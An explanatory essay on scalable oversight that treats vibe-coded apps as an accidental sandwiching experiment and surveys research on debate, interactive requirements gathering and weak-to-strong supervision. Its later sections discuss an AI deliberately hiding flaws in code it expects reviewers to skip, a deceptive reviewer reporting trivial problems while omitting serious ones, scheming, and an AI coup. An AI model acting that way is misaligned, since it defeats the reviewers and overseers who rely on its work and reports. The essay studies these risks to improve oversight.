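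Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that the supervisor cannot evaluate unaided. The goal in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) is for such methods to keep working after AI reaches broadly human-level performance. The paper cites earlier work by Dario Amodei and others (2016) for the idea. These methods are hard to test because, if nobody can judge an AI's work, nobody can tell whether the supervision succeeded.

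### Testing oversight while experts can still grade it

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by having non-experts supervise one of today's models on a task it knows more about than they do. They work without help from experts and stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well. Experts who know more than the model then grade the result, so the model's ability is "sandwiched" between that of the two groups.

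The experts also supervise the model themselves to find out how well it could have done. If the non-experts' version does worse, the researchers improve the method and try again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because if the AI surpassed every expert, nobody could grade the result.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which participants could only chat with the model. One group answered specialised exam questions. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words, which was not enough time to read it.

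| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, answers combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, partly because the participants found things they could check. Some asked the model for a quotation from the story and then looked it up. Others asked about each possible answer in a new conversation to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other.

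Participants also became overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. For 84 of the 100 questions, the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to check it.

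The experiment was easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked, whereas the physiotherapist never finds out whether her access rules are right. The experiment was also small, with only ten people hired. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer in each of the two groups, because those two did better than the model and so didn't count as non-experts.

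### An accidental sandwich

One of the earliest suggestions for a sandwiching experiment was to have people who can't code supervise a model that can. Something similar now happens every day on prompt-to-app platforms, although nobody designed it as research.

| | Sandwiching experiment | Vibe-coded app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-expert | Supervises the model with a method that researchers want to test | Tries the preview and asks for changes |
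| When supervision ends | The non-expert is convinced that the model does the task well | The builder clicks "Publish" |
| Expert | Grades every result | Finds flaws if she happens to look |
| Comparison | The same model under expert supervision | Usually none |
| Cost of a mistake | A lower score | Possibly other people's data |

Most builders have no oversight method beyond trying the app, which is the biggest difference from overseeing more capable AI. Their failures show what happens without a better method, but can't show that better methods would fail too. The evidence is also limited because security researchers choose which apps to examine, and some of the builders may be able to program.

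It isn't obvious that the AI belongs in the middle of this sandwich either. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as showing it good examples, gets it to do the task well. They call a capable model misaligned if it does badly when simply asked. Some of the missing protections fit this definition of misalignment. Adding the phrase "ready for production" more than halved how often an agent repeated old flaws, so the agent must often have been able to write the secure version. But in SusVibes, naming the type of weakness made only a few more features secure, which suggests that the model sometimes lacked the skill.

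At least one research team has deliberately set up a sandwiching experiment with vibe coding. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to help non-experts say what they want before a coding AI starts work. Their system divides the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user multiple-choice or ranking questions about each. It uses the answers to choose later questions, then writes a requirements document.

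Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 37 cases based on real websites and counted how many of each site's requirements appeared in the document. With GPT-5, the document included 48% of the requirements when a coding tool wrote it without asking questions, and 67% with the new method. The share rose from 46% to 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only from 60% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's abstract reports a 54% improvement, but this is relative to an open-ended conversation with Gemini, which did worse than asking no questions.

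This is promising for getting the calendar right but offers little evidence about security. The score measures how well the document matches what the user wants, and the physiotherapist can't want an access rule she has never heard of. An AI played the user in most of the experiments, and only one real non-expert took part, on ten cases. Zhou and colleagues also say their method isn't meant for safety-critical uses.

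Part of their training method could even discourage questions about security, because it rewarded the system for asking fewer questions that the user answered with "don't care". If the system asked the physiotherapist who may query her database directly and she answered "don't care", it would learn to ask such questions less often. She could answer "don't know" without penalty, but she would have to recognise that the question might matter.

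### From apps to more capable AI

The failures of vibe-coded apps suggest a more general argument:

1. The people who rely on an AI's work cannot evaluate some property that matters.
2. The visible success of the work tells them little about that property.
3. In vibe-coded apps, such flaws came to light because more expert people looked.
4. If an AI surpasses all human experts, there may be no more expert people to look.
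5. So if people deploy its work because it visibly succeeds, such flaws will stay in place.

The conclusion depends on two more assumptions, the first of which is that a more capable AI would still leave such flaws. On Endor Labs' benchmark, the newer version of Claude Fable produced more features that worked but were insecure than the older version did. But the benchmark concentrates on places where people have made mistakes before, and a much better model might make almost no mistakes of this kind.

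The argument also relies on the assumption that only an expert would expose the flaws. Attackers exposed Enrichlead's flaws by exploiting them, so harm can reveal a flaw that nobody looked for. Whether this is an acceptable way to discover flaws depends on how much harm they cause first.

### A laboratory is not a physiotherapist

The companies that build the most capable AI have advantages over the physiotherapist. Their engineers can read code and know the common flaws. They can run a model thousands of times before releasing it, study its inner workings and pay outsiders to attack it. If the failures of vibe-coded apps show only that unskilled people miss things, they have little bearing on these companies.

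But people who know how to judge a piece of work may still not have time to do it, which is why Zhou and colleagues call the weakness of human supervisors partly "situational". *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) argues that code review and later audits can't keep up with agents that produce millions of tokens (short pieces of text) or decisions an hour. It cites studies in which security warnings and technical debt rose tenfold within six months of teams adopting such agents. This is only a correlation, and a team that writes much more code will get more warnings even if the code is no worse.

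Engineers may also choose to look at less of the code. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy for coding agents, from 0 to 5. At level 2, a person approves each set of changes. At level 4, the agent plans, writes and tests the code by itself, and the person approves only the outcome, such as a finished app. At level 5, people approve only the policies that govern the agent and any exceptions to them. Unless she looks further, an engineer working at level 4 sees roughly what the physiotherapist sees. Willison admitted that his professional work had begun to resemble vibe coding, which suggests that even careful programmers can come to look at less of the code.

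An expert who can't read everything still has an advantage over the builder, because she can spot-check a random sample of the changes. If serious flaws are common, she will soon find one and know that her team shouldn't accept this AI's work unread. The physiotherapist could look at the same changes without recognizing the flaws.

Sampling is much less effective at catching rare flaws. If one change in 10,000 is seriously flawed, an expert who audits 100 changes at random has about a 1% chance of finding a flawed one. The flaws in vibe-coded apps are so common that a laboratory would probably notice similar ones in its own software, but it has less protection against a rare flaw that does enormous harm.

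The supply of experts could also shrink. Ge and colleagues report that AI tools increasingly do the work of junior developers, and warn that future developers may lack the skills to oversee AI unless their education changes. People learn to judge complicated code partly by writing simple code. If fewer people write it, there may be fewer good reviewers in ten years, even if AI never surpasses today's best reviewers.

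### Flaws that nobody hid

Most of the flaws in these apps look like omissions. The builder didn't ask for an access rule, the AI didn't write one, and there is no sign that it tried to hide this from her. Research on scalable oversight also has to consider AI that misleads people on purpose.

Vibe coding is a mild case in one respect, because its flaws are accidental. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 30 of an app's 100 files. If an accidental flaw is equally likely to be in any of them, she has a 30% chance of reading the right file. An AI that can tell which files she will read could deliberately put a flaw in one of the other 70, which would reduce her chance to zero. People who miss accidental flaws will probably miss more of the flaws that an AI hides on purpose.

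These remedies may not work against an AI that deceives deliberately. Accidental flaws tend to repeat, so a platform can write one test for open tables and run it on every app, but a deliberate flaw needn't resemble any earlier one. An AI that isn't trying to deceive will also help to find its own mistakes, as coding agents did when researchers asked them to review code they had just written. A deceptive AI might report trivial problems and omit the serious one. An AI reviewer's success with vibe-coded apps is therefore weak evidence that it could supervise a deceptive AI.

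Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how people might hand over nearly all the work of managing AI's risks, including developing safer successors and making strategic decisions. It says that the AIs must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people who rely on them, and must be sufficiently aligned and effective at the key tasks. The failures of vibe-coded apps are not evidence about scheming, but they show that an AI can fail at an important part of its task without any hostile aim, because nobody mentioned that part and nobody could see that it was missing.

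Researchers can study misleading AI without waiting for a model that tries to mislead people on its own. In a method called debate, a model argues both for and against a proposed answer, and a person decides which side is right. The physiotherapist hears no opposing argument when she asks whether her app is ready. In a debate, the model has to argue as well as it can for both sides, including the wrong one. Bowman and colleagues think this suits sandwiching well, because even a normally helpful model then gives the non-expert misleading arguments to see through.

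### Is checking easier than doing the work?

People often judge work they couldn't have produced. A diner can tell that a meal is good without being able to cook it. If checking is generally much easier than producing, people could supervise an AI that is far better than they are at the work.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI do what people intend), defends this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He is answering the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Drawing on practical experience in research and development, he writes that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

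John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that most of the things in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator, are worse than they could be in ways he has never noticed. He would have paid for better ones, but manufacturers have little reason to improve them because buyers don't know what to look for. He thinks alignment research delegated to AI would usually go wrong in the same way, though he gives a significant chance that it would succeed.

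In the comments on his post, Wentworth applied the argument to software. He imagined hiring a contractor who writes a large piece of code for an app. He would want to know that the code did what he intended and had no security holes, but writing a formal specification to check it against could take as long as writing the code. A reader imagined a customer who has only a vague idea of the app she wants and must rely on the programmer to suggest the questions she should be asking him.

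A more optimistic comment points out that a buyer needs only a product that improves her life, not the best possible one. It adds that she already has significant evidence if the software works in tests without doing anything strange. This is true of the clinic's calendar but not of the access rules, because an app without them passes the same tests.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several different tasks. Christiano's claim is very plausible for confirming a reported flaw, which may take only one request, but much less plausible for showing that no flaws remain, which Dijkstra said testing cannot do.

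Showing that work is correct can be harder than producing it. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. In practice, a reviewer can refuse a program she can't follow and ask for a simpler one. A laboratory or platform could insist on code that is easy to check, but the physiotherapist can't, because she doesn't know what such code looks like.

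Jan Leike applies the optimistic view to AI-written code in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He accepts that people would struggle to find subtle bugs in a large AI-written program. But he says that if a second AI points to a possible bug, people can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

A second AI could have done Wiz's job in repairing Moltbook, and the site's team could have checked each of its reports. But when the reports stopped, the team would still have had to judge whether any flaws remained that the AI couldn't find.

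Vibe-coded apps partly support each view. Wiz's researchers found Moltbook's open database within minutes, so checking was easy for people who knew what to look for. The builders didn't know, which is Wentworth's point about buyers. His argument also covers cases where even a specialist would need a long investigation, but most of these apps don't seem to need one.

Other work that people might delegate to AI is harder to check than an app. The table compares the clinic's app with research on whether a new AI system is safe. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

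| Job | The clinic's app | Research on whether a new AI is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm a reported flaw | Send one request | Easy for a mistake in a calculation, harder for a doubtful assumption |
| Find a flaw | Hours for a specialist, sometimes minutes | Unknown, and specialists may disagree about what counts as one |
| Show that no serious flaw remains | Hard, but possible if the access rules are short | May require predicting how the AI will behave in situations that are too dangerous to test |

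App security is an easy case because anyone can settle a dispute about a leak by fetching the data. If an AI does research and concludes that its successor will behave well in control of important systems, the most direct test would be to give the successor that control. Experts can still look for errors in the AI's reasoning, but they can't demonstrate the result as Wiz did when it changed a post on Moltbook.

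### Will people find the flaws in time?

People found the flaws in Moltbook and the education app after launch, and engineers have improved many other technologies by studying their failures. Perhaps people don't need to verify an AI's work fully in advance, as long as they notice and fix problems.

Christiano agrees that this is how humanity usually solves technical problems, but doubts it will be enough for AI. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late. The app platforms show a smaller version of this problem. An app without access rules can please its builder and attract users, so no one needs to add the rules for it to succeed commercially.

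Christiano accepts that people have to get the most important attempt at alignment right, but he expects them to learn a great deal beforehand from experiments and failures with earlier systems. On this view, the failures of vibe-coded apps are useful because they are small enough to study.

Repairing failures after they happen works only if somebody notices the problem, the damage is bearable, and the lesson reaches the next system. Apps meet these conditions unevenly. Khan noticed the education app's flaws, but Lovable's support desk closed his ticket without replying. A leaked medical record cannot be made private again, although the clinic and most of its patients will recover. When a flaw let users see other users' source code, Lovable fixed it for new projects but not for existing ones.

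Repair also has to keep pace with the work. Suppose programmers add n serious flaws each month, and people find and fix a share f of the existing ones each month. The number of unfixed flaws then settles at about

n ÷ f.

If 100 new flaws appear each month and half of the existing ones are fixed, about 200 remain. If AI lets the programmers write ten times as much code with the same rate of flaws, n rises to 1,000. If the number of reviewers stays the same and they can cover only a tenth as large a share of the code, f falls to 5% and about 20,000 flaws remain. Ten times as much code then leaves a hundred times as many unfixed flaws. These numbers are invented, and AI reviewers could raise f again, so the outcome depends on whether checking speeds up as much as writing does.

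Very capable AI might do damage that people can't recover from. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently take power from people, who have little opportunity to resist. Nobody could then study the failure and fix the next version. People who expect AI to improve gradually can reply that weaker systems would fail in similar but less harmful ways first. The failures of vibe-coded apps don't show who is right, because a flaw in something like a booking system can't give anyone that kind of power.

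### When nobody is more expert

Even if AI surpasses human experts, people can still check its work if they know which property to check and have a reliable test for it. The people who found these flaws didn't need to be better than the AI at building apps. Wiz's researchers needed to know that a database might be open and how to request data from it. Similarly, somebody who always loses to a chess program can still confirm that she is in checkmate.

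So the danger is greatest for properties that no human has thought of. The physiotherapist did not know that access control was needed, but Wiz was familiar with that requirement. A very capable AI might create systems with important requirements that nobody knows about, and no existing checklist or closed default would cover them.

One possible answer is to use AI to supervise AI. Ge and colleagues describe setups where a person oversees a coding agent with help from several weaker AI tools, each handling a simpler part of the job. They also describe DebateCoder, in which two models write code and tests designed to break each other's code, and revise until everything passes. This helps with flaws their tests cover. But Ge and colleagues also cite evidence that AI agents working on scientific discovery make correlated errors because they share assumptions and data, so two models could miss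 the same requirement.

Another approach relies on a strong model performing better than the weak supervisor that trains it. In an OpenAI experiment that Ge and colleagues describe, researchers trained GPT-4 on the imperfect guidance of a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. With some changes to the training method, GPT-4 reached results comparable to those of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor's level but below its own full ability. If something similar happened with apps, an AI supervised by novices would write safer code than the novices could recognise, but not the safest code it was capable of.

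A weaker supervisor can probably oversee a stronger AI only up to a point. Ge and colleagues cite theoretical work in which oversight succeeds much less often once the AI is several hundred Elo points stronger than its overseer. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player can expect to take about 91% of the available points. Supervising an AI differs from playing chess, so the exact number matters less than the suggestion that overseers have to improve along with the systems they supervise.

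Someone also has to test whether these methods work, which is easiest while experts can still grade the results. Vibe-coded apps would be a good subject for a sandwiching experiment. Researchers could ask several hundred people who can't program to build the same kind of booking app. Some would get only the usual preview, some would also answer guided questions about who should see what, and others would get an AI reviewer that demonstrates any leak it finds. When she decided to publish, each builder would say how confident she was that her app was secure. Security experts would then audit every app, along with some they had built themselves using the same AI.

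The builders' confidence would matter as much as the number of flaws. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, help from the model made people more accurate but also overconfident. An aid with the same effect here would make apps safer, but builders might also trust them with more sensitive data. A better aid would make builders less confident when their apps had flaws, so that they didn't release the unsafe ones.

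The researchers could also tell the AI to hide a flaw in some of the apps and mislead the builder about it. An aid that caught the accidental flaws but missed the hidden ones could still be useful to the physiotherapist, but it would be a poor choice for supervising an AI that might be deceptive.
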